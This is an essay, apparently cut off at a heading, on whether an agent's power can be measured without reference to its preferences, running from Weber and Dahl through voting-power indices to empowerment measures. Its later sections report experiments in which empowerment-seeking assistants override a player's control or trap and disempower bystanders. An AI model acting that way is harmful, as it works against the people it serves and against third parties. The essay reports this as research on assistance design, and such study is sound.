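# Power and Preferences: Can an Agent's Power Be Defined Without Reference to What It Wants?

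## What power, preferences and a measure of power are

In the social sciences and philosophy, power is roughly the ability of an agent, such as a person or group, to affect what happens. Political scientists write about a president's power over a legislature, voting theorists about a state's power in an international council, and economists about one side's power in a bargain. They have no agreed definition of power. One long-running dispute is whether a definition must refer to the agent's preferences, meaning how the agent itself ranks possible results from better to worse. Some theorists hold that an agent's power depends only on its options and the rules it acts under. Others hold that power is the ability to get what one wants, so it can't be defined without reference to wants.

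Nora sits on a committee whose other members happen to agree with her about everything. Every vote ends the way she wants, but would have ended the same way if she had voted against it. Vera sits on a different committee, whose rules let her overturn any result by signing a form. She has never wanted to, and never has. Nora has plenty of power if power means getting one's way, but she seems to have none if it means being able to change what happens. Vera has a great deal of power in that second sense.

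Theorists distinguish success from decisiveness. An agent has success when the outcome is the one they wanted, whatever brought it about, and is decisive when a change in their own vote or action would change the outcome. Nora has success without decisiveness, which many writers call luck.

### Weber, Russell and Dahl

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. This definition refers to wants twice, as the actor's will and as the resistance of the others. The economists Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, quote a separate passage in which Weber defined power as the chance of people to realize their will "even against the resistance" of others. The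 word "even" makes it plainer that nobody need actually resist, and that power depends on what would happen if somebody did. Nora's colleagues would outvote her, so her perfect record is no evidence of power. Vera would prevail, but she has no contrary will to carry out, so she counts as powerful only if "his own will" covers whatever she might come to will.

Weber considered the concept of power very broad, since almost any personal quality or circumstance could let someone impose his will. He also defined a narrower concept, imperative control (*Herrschaft*), as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. This definition refers to a command but not to the commander's will. It still involves the wants of the people who obey, because Weber required a minimum of voluntary submission, meaning some interest in obeying.

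The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the agent's own wants central to power. In *Power*, Russell (1938) defined it as "the production of intended effects", so someone who causes a flood by accident has not exercised power. If two people have similar desires, and one achieves everything the other achieves and something more, that person has more power. But Russell thought that power cannot always be compared this way. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one succeeds only in painting good pictures while the other succeeds only in becoming rich, he saw no way to estimate which has more power. Read literally, his definition also covers only the effects people actually produce, and Vera has produced nothing. The obvious fix is to define power as a capacity to produce intended effects, but then we face the same question as with Weber, whether these are the effects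 she intends now or any effects she could intend.

The political scientist Robert Dahl took a different line in 1957. For Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A man who stands on a corner and "commands" American drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, although they all comply. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual route does. Dahl turned this into a number:

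M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts in a certain way, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. Suppose a student, Jones, has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if his teacher threatens to fail him. The teacher's power over Jones's holiday reading is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

Dahl pointed out that M does not depend on what A intends. M can even be negative. If a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably make his son go swimming instead, the father has a measurable effect on his son, but not the one the father wants. M does depend implicitly on what B wants, since the threat moves Jones because he would rather read the book than fail the course.

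Nora's case also arises as a practical problem in Dahl's paper. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 United States senators by influence, using roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954. They compared how often the Senate passed measures a senator supported with how often it passed measures he opposed. Dahl saw that a "chameleon", a senator who always guesses the majority's view and votes with it, would rank at the top without having any influence. He attributed this to the data rather than the concept, since roll calls do not show what a senator did before the vote. The same is true of Nora, even though her agreement is sincere.

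Later writers disagree about whether A's wants belong in the definition. In *A mathematical theory of power*, De Luca (2024) collects several definitions and notes that some, like Dahl's, require only that B's behaviour or welfare change. Others, like the economist Samuel Bowles's, also require that the change further A's interests. De Luca sides with the second group.

### Five formulas, and one case on which they disagree

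Mathematical definitions of power still differed in 1964, when the political scientist William Riker compared five of them in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*. One was by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, and the others were by the political scientists James March and Dahl, the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright and the sociologist Georg Karlsson. Riker applied all five to a case with three participants who have equal chances to influence the outcome and no chance to influence each other.

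| Definition | What it measures | Riker's three participants | Whose wants appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | Share of all orderings of the voters in which this voter's vote is the one that completes a winning majority | 1/3 each | Nobody's, on the face of it |
| March | How far one participant's choice narrows the possible outcomes, compared with another's | Equal | Nobody's |
| Dahl | Change that A's act makes to the probability of B's act | 0 | B's, implicitly |
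| Cartwright | Greatest strength of any act of A on B: force to comply minus force to resist | 0 | B's, as drives |
| Karlsson | Gap between the most and the least reward that A can leave B with | 0 | B's, as utilities |

So on three of the five definitions, three people who jointly settle everything have no power. Riker called Shapley–Shubik power ego-oriented, because it concerns one's own hold on the outcome, and Karlsson's kind other-oriented, because it concerns what one can do to somebody else. Shapley–Shubik power always adds up to one, so if one voter loses some, another gains it, whereas other-oriented power can vanish from a group. Riker traced the split to two ideas of cause. People who want a recipe for making someone else act look for other-oriented power, and people who want a full explanation of an outcome look for ego-oriented power. He admitted that his first impulse was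 to banish the concept of power, but he recommended instead that theorists revise it in the ego-oriented direction.

Only Karlsson's formula contains utilities, and they belong to the person subject to the power. But Riker suspected that the Shapley–Shubik formula also contains utilities implicitly. In an addendum he built a more general index, which counts how often each voter is necessary to a winning coalition. For three voters with 50, 49 and 1 votes, it gives 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. To get the Shapley–Shubik figures from his own index, he had to assign each voter a utility of 1 for casting the vote that completes the majority and 0 otherwise. He only conjectured that this works in general. If it does, the Shapley–Shubik formula assumes something about what voters want, even though no utilities appear in it.

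### Outcomes, game forms and games

Several of these disagreements are easier to state in the vocabulary of game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decisions. An outcome, such as "the proposal passes", is a possible result of a decision or interaction, described without saying who likes it. A preference is a particular agent's ranking of outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that reflects both this ranking and how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

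The zero and the unit of utilities are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales. This is a problem for Karlsson's measure, because doubling all of B's utilities doubles A's power over B even though B's preferences do not change. Comparing A's power over B with A's power over C requires a common scale for B and C, which cannot be derived from their preferences alone.

A game form consists of the players, the strategies open to each and the outcome of every combination of strategies. Napel and Widgrén also include the order in which the players move and what they know when they move. A game form contains no information about what anyone wants, and adding the players' preferences over the outcomes turns it into a game.

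Nora sits on a committee with Ben and Cara. Each votes yes or no on a proposal, and the majority decides. This game form has eight combinations of votes and two outcomes. If each member has a definite preference for or against the proposal, eight games fit it. When everyone votes sincerely, Nora wins in the two games where all three members agree and loses in the two where Ben and Cara both disagree with her. The winning Nora and the losing Nora differ only in the preferences of the people around them, while Vera differs from both in the game form itself. The theorists Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler hold that power lies only in the strategies a game form provides, so anyone who accepts their view must give both Noras the same power.

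### A measure for three voters

The psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a way to measure this power in 1946. According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), other scholars forgot his work and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in the 1960s, so many authors call it the Banzhaf measure. Penrose supposed that the other voters vote independently, each with an even chance of yes or no, and defined a voter's power as the probability that she is decisive. For Nora there are four cases.

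| Ben | Cara | Probability | If Nora votes yes | If Nora votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | Passes | Passes |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | Passes | Fails |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | Passes | Fails |
| No | No | 1/4 | Fails | Fails |

Her vote matters when Ben and Cara vote differently, which happens with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The same holds for Ben and Cara, so all three have a Penrose measure of 1/2.

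Penrose started from success, not from decisiveness. His 1946 measure was the amount by which a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. Nora loses only when both others vote against her, so her chance of winning is 3/4 and the excess is 1/4. Penrose stated that this excess is always half the probability of being decisive, and in 1952 he doubled his measure, which brings it to the 1/2 above. Felsenthal and Machover call the relation Penrose's identity:

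r − 1/2 = ψ/2

Here r is the probability of being on the winning side and ψ (psi) is the probability of being decisive. The identity depends on votes being independent and equally likely to be yes or no. If Nora's colleagues always agree with her, her r is 1 and her ψ is 0.

The Shapley–Shubik index gives each of the three voters 1/3, and the difference from the Penrose measure of 1/2 is more than a matter of scaling. Suppose the committee switches to unanimity. Nora is now decisive only when Ben and Cara both vote yes, so her Penrose measure falls to 1/4. Her Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/3, because it measures only her share of a fixed total. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Penrose measure describes a voter's influence over whether proposals pass, while the Shapley–Shubik index, as its inventors derived it, describes her expected share of a prize that the winners divide.

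Dahl's measure seems closer to the other measures here than in Riker's comparison. Riker got zeros because he asked what one participant can do to another. In his earlier Senate study, Dahl had asked about a senator's effect on the whole Senate, and we can do the same for the committee. The proposal passes with probability 3/4 if Nora votes yes and 1/4 if she votes no. The difference is 1/2, which is again the Penrose measure.

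### Where wants can enter

Theorists who say that power does or does not depend on preferences may have quite different preferences in mind:

- The agent's own actual wants. These are the "will" in Weber and the "intended" in Russell.
- Other people's actual wants. These lie behind Weber's resistance, Jones's fear of failing and Karlsson's utilities.
- A distribution of wants that the theorist assumes, with no claim that anybody has them. Penrose's coin-tossing voters are the standard case, if one takes their votes to express what they want.

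Nora's score with her agreeable colleagues depends heavily on this choice. She scores 1 if we measure how often she gets what she actually wants. She scores 0 if we measure how often her vote matters given what Ben and Cara actually want, because they always agree with her and so never split. Under Penrose's assumed votes, she scores 1/2. Napel and Widgrén note that an agent's own wants can also affect her power indirectly, because other people often act on what they expect her to do.

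People on either side of the dispute may also be defending different claims. One is that "power" can't be defined without mentioning what agents want. Another is that power can't be measured without referring to those wants. A third is that we need to know an agent's wants to predict whether and how it will use its power. The third is hardly controversial, because even a theorist who thinks power is purely a matter of rules can agree that we must know something about what Vera wants to foresee that she will leave her form unsigned.

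The measurement claim is harder to judge. Braham and Holler compare power to solubility, which a lump of salt has whether or not anyone drops it in water. Napel and Widgrén answer that some salts are more soluble than others. We can say that an agent has power if it could affect the outcome in some circumstances, but to measure that power we must combine many circumstances into a single figure, which requires weighting them. Napel and Widgrén accept that an agent's power within one given set of circumstances can be stated without preferences. They think the weights depend on preferences, because what the players want makes some circumstances likely and others impossible.

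Vera can reverse the result however the others vote, so her probability of being decisive is 1 on any weighting. Nora is decisive in two of the four cases, so her probability can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how likely those two are. In his first paper, Banzhaf declined to assume anything about how likely the combinations of votes are and simply counted them. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no justification for giving the combinations equal weight. Penrose defended his even odds on the ground that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, but this doesn't settle whether the coin tosses represent uncertainty about what people want or only about how they will vote.

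## The view that power lies in the rules and the options alone

Nora's committee has a rule book that sets who may vote, what they may vote for and how many votes a proposal needs. On the strictest version of the view that power doesn't depend on wants, we can work out how much power she has from the rule book alone. Braham and Holler (2005) defend this version in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*. They claim that power lies only in the game form, and that we learn nothing more about who has it by adding the players' preferences.

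They were answering theorists who had begun to build "strategic" power indices, which derive a player's power from how rational players would behave given what they want. In one disputed case, from Napel and Widgrén, a large shareholder needs the support of either of two small shareholders to set a company's policy. She offers one of them almost nothing, and he accepts because otherwise she would go to the other. Each small shareholder could bring down a winning coalition by leaving it, but doing so would only leave him worse off. Napel and Widgrén concluded that the two are more or less powerless.

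### Power as an ability

Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, sets out the joint argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To say that an agent has power is to say that it is able to do something, namely affect outcomes. Braham and Holler take the term "generic ability" for this from the philosopher Peter Morriss.
2. An ability is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions. If the agent wanted a particular outcome, it has an action that would bring that outcome about, and the outcome would not come about without it.
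3. This conditional can be true of an agent who has no such want.
4. So preferences affect whether an agent uses its power, but not whether it has any.
5. Without preferences, what remains is the players, their strategies and the outcomes. That is the game form, so power lies there.

To support the third step, Braham and Holler imagine Robinson Crusoe alone with a laptop, on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a DVD of Wagner's *Parsifal*. He likes Stevenson and hates Wagner, so he always reads. But he has the disc and knows how to play it, so he can watch the opera. If preferences counted towards power, his dislike of Wagner would make him unable to press play. They compare the strategic theorists to Bruno, a child in a Lewis Carroll novel, who insists that he can learn more if he likes but can't if he doesn't like.

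They make the same point about the fourth step by comparing power with solubility, and they give a political example. The United States Congress has the power to override a presidential veto by a two-thirds majority, even if the president never vetoes anything. Morriss uses the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of equating having a power with using it. Anyone who thinks Vera is powerless because she has never signed her form makes this mistake.

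One could object that someone is really able to do something only if he can want to do it. Braham and Holler answer that if someone truly cannot bring himself to do something, because of a phobia, for example, we should remove that action from his list of strategies, which changes the game form.

They don't deny that we need preferences to predict what an agent will do with its power and to say what that power is worth to it. Braham and Holler cite Thomas Hobbes, who observed in *Leviathan* that an able commander of soldiers fetches a great price in wartime and much less in peace. He can still command an army after his price falls.

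The small shareholders seem a harder case, because they are weak relative to another player. Braham and Holler reply that this weakness comes from what they know. If the first small shareholder can't tell whether the large one has already approached the second, he might infer that she has and that the second refused. He could then hold out for more, and she might agree. Only the players' information has changed, not what they want, and information is part of the game form. This reply shows that information affects bargaining, but not that wants have no effect. If the small shareholder cared more about thwarting the large one than about money, he would get a different deal with the same information.

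### Whether the core theorem is a theorem

Braham and Holler's main claim is that if a player's power is an ability to affect outcomes, then no measure of that power may take account of whether the player wants to affect them. They call this the core theorem of the measurement of power, though they admit that it is not a theorem in the formal sense. They support it with an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "able", without axioms or a proof.

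The claim is a conditional whose if-clause stipulates what "power" means. Someone who agrees with Russell that power is the production of intended effects can accept the conditional, reject its if-clause, and still put intentions into the definition. Braham himself writes that he does not claim his definitions are the fixed usages of the terms. The argument works better against theorists who start from ability. They switch from what a player can do to what he will do if they say that he can swing the outcome, and then that he has no swing because he wouldn't want to use it.

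The conclusion about game forms also does not follow from the core theorem alone. The theorem excludes only the player's own preferences, and Braham and Holler say in a footnote that they leave aside whether the *other* players' preferences belong in a measure of his power. A game form leaves out everybody's preferences, so it takes a further premise to conclude that power lies only there. This makes no difference for Robinson, who is alone, but it does for Nora, because Ben's and Cara's wants affect how often her vote matters. One could ignore everything Nora wants, as the core theorem requires, and still measure her power by what Ben and Cara want. Napel and Widgrén exploit this gap in their reply.

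### What a coalition can guarantee

Is there a way to describe power that uses the game form and nothing else? Braham and Holler point to a tool that game theorists call an effectivity function. A coalition, which here means any set of players including a single one, is effective for a set of outcomes if its members can guarantee that the result falls within that set. In symbols, a coalition S is effective for a set of outcomes B if

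there is a joint strategy σ_S such that, for every σ_−S, π(σ_S, σ_−S) ∈ B

where σ_−S stands for what everyone outside the coalition does, and π is the function that turns all the strategies into an outcome. Being effective for a small set is a strong power and being effective for a large one is a weak power. Everybody is effective for the set of all outcomes, since something in that set is bound to happen.

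For Nora, Ben and Cara, the definition gives the following results under majority rule and under unanimity:

| Who acts together | Majority: can force "passes" | Majority: can force "fails" | Unanimity: can force "passes" | Unanimity: can force "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one voter | No | No | No | Yes |
| Any two voters | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under majority rule, no single voter can force an outcome, but any two voters together can force any outcome. The table uses no information about preferences or probabilities.

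The political scientist Nicholas Miller builds a theory of power on this basis in *Power in Game Forms* (2007). He uses a table with one row for each strategy of a coalition and one column for each combination of strategies the other players might choose. If some outcome never appears in a row, the coalition can rule it out by choosing that row. Miller calls this preclusive power. If only one outcome appears in a row, the coalition can force it, and this is affirmative power. A coalition that can force one outcome, presumably the status quo, has a veto. A coalition that can force every outcome is all-powerful, and if a single player is all-powerful, the arrangement is dictatorial.

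Vera's committee is a dictatorship in this sense, because she can force either outcome by waiting for the result and signing her form if she dislikes it. It makes no difference that she never has. Under majority rule, both of Nora's rows contain "passes" and "fails", so she has neither kind of power on her own. Under unanimity, her "no" row contains only "fails", so she has a veto.

The definitions alone imply that two coalitions with no members in common can't have the power to force different outcomes, because both could act at once and produce a contradiction. One coalition's affirmative power is therefore limited by what the remaining players can rule out. Nora and Ben can force a proposal through under majority rule because Cara can't block it alone, but they lose that power under unanimity, where she can.

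Preferences come into Miller's theory only when he asks what will happen. One outcome is "effectively preferred" to another if some coalition can rule out the second and all its members prefer every remaining outcome to it. Miller shows that no arrangement short of dictatorship can guarantee that exactly one outcome will survive all such challenges, whatever the players want. Braham and Holler likewise recommend using the game form to determine who has which powers, and preferences to help explain how people use them.

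Miller's theory cannot rank every pair of coalitions. It compares them by inclusion, so one coalition has at least as much power as another if it can do everything the other can. Adding members to a coalition therefore never weakens it. But suppose Ben can block a new road and Cara can block a tax rise. Neither can do everything the other can, so to rank them we would have to count or weigh the outcomes, which raises further problems.

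### From guarantees to a number

Effectivity also assigns Nora no power under majority rule, just as it assigns none to a spectator without a vote. We can distinguish them by looking at larger coalitions, since Nora and Ben together can pass a proposal but Ben and the spectator can't. Braham and Holler similarly say that a player has power if there are circumstances in which the outcome depends on what she does. Nora has power by this test because her vote decides the outcome whenever Ben and Cara disagree, while the spectator has none because the outcome never depends on what she does.

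But this test gives only a yes or a no. Braham and Holler accept that saying a player has power does not say how much, and that a power index "aggregates these ascriptions of non-redundancy in some way". Which way matters a good deal. For the three shareholders, the established indices give these figures:

| Index | Large shareholder | Each small shareholder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose measure (Banzhaf) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 to 1 |
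| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 4 to 1 |
| Public Good Index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 to 1 |

Holler's own Public Good Index counts only minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left, and gives each player a share according to how many of them he belongs to. All three indices satisfy the core theorem, since none is defined by what the player wants. Depending on the index, the large shareholder has two, three or four times the power of a small one, and the game form doesn't determine which index is right.

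A numerical measure of an agent's power can even fall when she can guarantee more. When Nora's committee switches from majority rule to unanimity, she gains a veto and can still force everything she could force on her own before. She is therefore more powerful by inclusion, but her Penrose measure falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

In 1971, as Felsenthal and Machover recount, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished a member's power to prevent action from her power to initiate it. Her power to prevent action is the probability that her vote is critical given that the proposal passes, and her power to initiate action is the probability that it is critical given that the proposal fails.

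| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose measure | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Power to prevent | 1/2 | 1 |
| Power to initiate | 1/2 | 1/7 |

Under unanimity no proposal can pass without Nora's consent, so her power to prevent is complete. But seven of the eight combinations of votes now defeat the proposal, and changing her vote would rescue it in only one of those seven. Effectivity covers only what Nora can guarantee, so it reflects her greater power to block proposals but not her reduced power to rescue them. The Penrose measure combines the two. Whether Nora should welcome the new rule depends on whether she expects to want proposals passed or stopped.

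### Influence and prizes

Some of the disagreement among the indices goes away if they measure different things. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish I-power, the influence that the Penrose measure describes, from P-power, the expected share of a prize that the Shapley–Shubik index describes.

In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover contrasts I-power with P-power. With I-power, people vote for or against a bill on its merits, and the result applies to everyone however they voted. They don't need to bargain, so the notion makes sense even if the ballot is secret. With P-power, people vote to be on the winning side and collect a share. They have to bargain beforehand and make binding agreements, which a secret ballot would make impossible because nobody could tell who had kept their word.

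I-power also has an absolute size, whereas P-power is only a share. Machover compares two committees of seven, one deciding by majority and the other by unanimity. Every member of either committee has one seventh of the total, but a member of the majority committee is decisive whenever the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of 64 cases, or 5/16. A member of the unanimity committee is decisive in one case in 64. Machover adds that a voter who expects to disagree with everyone else will still prefer unanimity, and names this attitude after Margaret Thatcher's in Europe.

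P-power depends on preferences because it assumes that every voter wants as much of the prize as possible. This fits Riker's suspicion that utilities are hidden in the Shapley–Shubik formula, at least when one reads the formula as its inventors did. Machover also thinks that nobody has found a convincing account of how more than two players would bargain over the prize, so he regards P-power as the shakier of the two notions.

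I-power is the better candidate for a measure of power that doesn't refer to what voters want. Machover grants that payoffs influence how people vote, but says they are not part of the voting rule. Calculating I-power requires only the rule and the assumption that the other voters each vote yes or no independently, with equal probability.

### Whether the coin tosses stand for preferences

Felsenthal and Machover defend the coin tosses as a way of expressing ignorance. The measure is *a priori*: it deliberately leaves out everything we might know about the particular voters. The designer of a constitution can't know who will sit in its assembly in fifty years or what they will vote on, and has no reason to think one combination of votes more likely than another. Coleman similarly distinguished the formal power that a constitution gives from the power people have in practice, which he called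 behavioural. His formulas for formal power also assumed independent votes with even odds.

Banzhaf reached this defence gradually. In 1965 he simply counted the combinations of votes. By 1966 he was calling them "equally possible" a priori, and by 1968 equally likely.

The economist Max Albert objected that a theory built on coin tosses can neither predict nor explain real votes. He also rejected the principle of insufficient reason, which says to treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. Felsenthal and Machover, in *The voting power approach*, answered that the theory was avowedly a priori, so Albert didn't need to argue that it wasn't empirical. That seems a fair answer to his first objection, since a measure can be useful for comparing rules without forecasting votes.

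The second complaint is harder to dismiss, because ignorance doesn't always lead to the same number. If we know nothing about how Ben and Cara will vote, we might treat the four combinations of their votes as equally likely. They split in two of the four, so Nora's power is 1/2. But we might equally treat zero, one and two yes votes from them as equally likely. They split only if there is one yes vote, so Nora's power is 1/3.

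The 1/3 is also her Shapley–Shubik index. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that this index is a voter's probability of being decisive if all voters share the same chance *p* of voting yes, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ben and Cara split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which averages 1/3 over all values of *p*. Felsenthal and Machover object that this isn't real ignorance, because it assumes that voters behave like clones. A common *p* does make Ben's vote evidence about Cara's, but treating the votes as independent is an assumption too, because it means that one person's opinion is no guide to another's.

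Formally, these assumptions are about votes, and the arithmetic would be the same if Ben and Cara voted out of habit or took bribes. But on Machover's own account of I-power, each voter votes yes if she prefers the bill to pass and no if she prefers it to fail. If so, assuming that their votes are independent and evenly balanced amounts to assuming that their preferences are.

Other remarks from the same circle support this reading. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argued that the strategic measures are a natural generalisation of Banzhaf's. On that view, the same kind of measure covers both cases, and the coin tosses stand in for the information about preferences that we lack. Holler (2001), in a reply of the same title, defended a different weighting, in which all orderings of the voters are equally likely, as a way to represent preferences behind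 a veil of ignorance. Four years later, he and Braham argued that power lies only in the game form.

So the Penrose measure does assume something about what the other voters might want, at least when votes express wants. The assumption isn't meant to describe anybody in particular, and Nora's own preferences don't enter her score. The core theorem therefore still holds, as does the claim that the game form settles what each coalition can guarantee. But the game form alone doesn't determine amounts of power, because the same game form gives Nora 1/2 or 1/3 depending on what we assume about her colleagues.

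### Empowerment

For a single agent with no colleagues, this particular problem disappears. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings that makes no reference to goals. They called it empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the formula as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here *s* is the agent's present situation, A is a sequence of actions of a chosen length, and S′ is the situation the agent ends up in. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about where the agent ends up. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line, the most information a sender can get through it. Empowerment treats the world as the line, with the agent's actions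 as the input and their results as the output.

If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the agent can reach. For example, an agent in a row of five rooms can go left, go right or stay put, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall.

| Where the agent starts | Rooms reachable in one step | Empowerment | Rooms reachable in two steps | Empowerment |
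|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle room | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| End room | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Any room, all doors locked | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The end room shows why the formula takes a maximum. Two of the three actions there, staying put and walking into the wall, have the same result. If the agent picked all three equally often, its actions would carry only 0.92 bits. If it left half the time, they would carry the full bit. The maximum measures what the agent's actions could convey, whether or not the agent behaves this way, which matches Braham and Holler's distinction between having an ability and using it. The calculation doesn't depend on what the rooms contain or which one the agent would like to be in.

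Empowerment also distinguishes control over outcomes from the number of possible outcomes. If an agent can end up in a thousand places but chance alone decides which, its actions carry no information about where it will end up, so its empowerment is zero.

Measuring an agent's empowerment doesn't require knowing its preferences, but when other people are involved, we again need a forecast of their behaviour. We can calculate Nora's empowerment by treating her vote as the action and the committee's decision as the result. If Ben and Cara each toss a coin to decide how to vote, the proposal passes with probability 3/4 when she votes yes and 1/4 when she votes no, and her empowerment is about 0.19 bits. If they always vote alike, it is 0, and if they always split, it is one bit. Vera, who can see the result before deciding whether to sign, has one bit whatever her colleagues do.

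### Helping people whose goals are unknown

A measure of control that ignores goals is useful for building machines that help people. Such a machine usually infers what the person wants and then helps with that, which works badly if the inference is wrong. Du and colleagues tried rewarding the machine for increasing the person's empowerment instead.

In their first experiment, a simulated person on a grid tried to walk to a goal but was hemmed in by blocks too heavy for the person to move. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The researchers compared an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful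 trials in parentheses.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
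| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

The assistants that inferred the person's goal failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave them no new clue. The empowering assistant never failed, but its help was slower because it opened routes the person had no use for. Inferring the goal was better if the list of possible goals was short and correct.

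In the second experiment, 20 human participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a marked site, with help from a software copilot that couldn't see the site. Each played 50 rounds with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. On average, they landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, which tended to steady the craft and slow it down, making it easier to steer. Participants also rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

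This is weaker evidence for a goal-free measure than it looks. True empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random simulations. Both copilots also learned from a reward for landing at the right site. The experiment shows that a bonus for control helps a machine that has already learned from what people want, but it doesn't show that control is enough by itself.

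When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to many places and one on the ground can't. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster way to estimate empowerment. It also describes what is perhaps the main risk of the approach: maximising empowerment may conflict with a person's goal if pursuing that goal limits what else she can do. Braham and Holler could accept all of this, because how much power someone has is a separate question from how much that power is worth to her. The copilot kept the player's options open, as the measure required, but the player wanted to land. An assistant that maximises a person's power may leave her with power that is worth little to her.

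Other people cause a further problem, which Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) investigated in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They put three agents on a five-by-five grid: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with goals of her own. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted those in which the bystander had less empowerment than she would have had if the assistant had acted at random.

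| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing her did nothing for the user. But the goal-inferring assistants did at least as much damage by these figures, and far more when they could freeze the bystander, so ignoring the user's wants did not cause the harm. Both kinds of assistant served the user and gave no weight to anyone else.

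Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the ordinary empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected fewer rewards as a result. The researchers chose to weight the two people equally, and they acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

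Their measure, effective empowerment, also differs from Klyubin's because it drops the maximum and calculates the information that people's actions carry given how those people actually behave. They say that a person locked in a room with a key has more effective empowerment than a person without one, even if she never chooses to leave. That is true of Klyubin's measure but needn't be true of theirs, because if someone always does the same thing, her actions carry no information, whatever else she could have done. Vera, who never signs her form, has one bit of empowerment but zero effective empowerment.

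## The view that power is getting what one wants, and how luck differs from power

The copilot that kept a lunar lander hovering gave the player many options, but the player wanted to land. People mostly seek power to get what they want, so it seems natural to measure an agent's power by how well it can do that. The political philosopher Brian Barry mocked the alternative in his 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?". According to Braham, Barry thought a committee whose members enjoyed the process but didn't care about the outcome would be as frustrating as "a brothel all of whose customers were voyeurs".

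Governments seem to think about voting rules in terms of getting what they want. In 2000, European Union members negotiated at Nice over how many votes each would have in the Council of Ministers. Laruelle, Valenciano Llovera and Martínez Rico (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, quote the practitioner Moberg, who saw hardly any sign that governments wanted to be decisive. They wanted to protect their essential interests together with like-minded countries, whether or not their own votes tipped the result.

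Laruelle and colleagues conclude that success is a better basis than decisiveness for recommending a voting rule. They grant that decisiveness may be closer to what people ordinarily mean by power, so Braham and Holler could accept their conclusion. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, go further and define power as the ability "to get what you want". They see no point in asking what power really is, because a definition only has to help with the question at hand. They also ask why anyone should care what a player is able to do if doing it would be irrational.

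Success alone can't be power, though. Braham gives the example of a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. Like Nora among her agreeable colleagues, the slave always gets what he wants and may have no power at all. Anyone who ties power to getting one's way therefore has to separate what an agent brings about from what it would have got anyway.

### Barry's division of success

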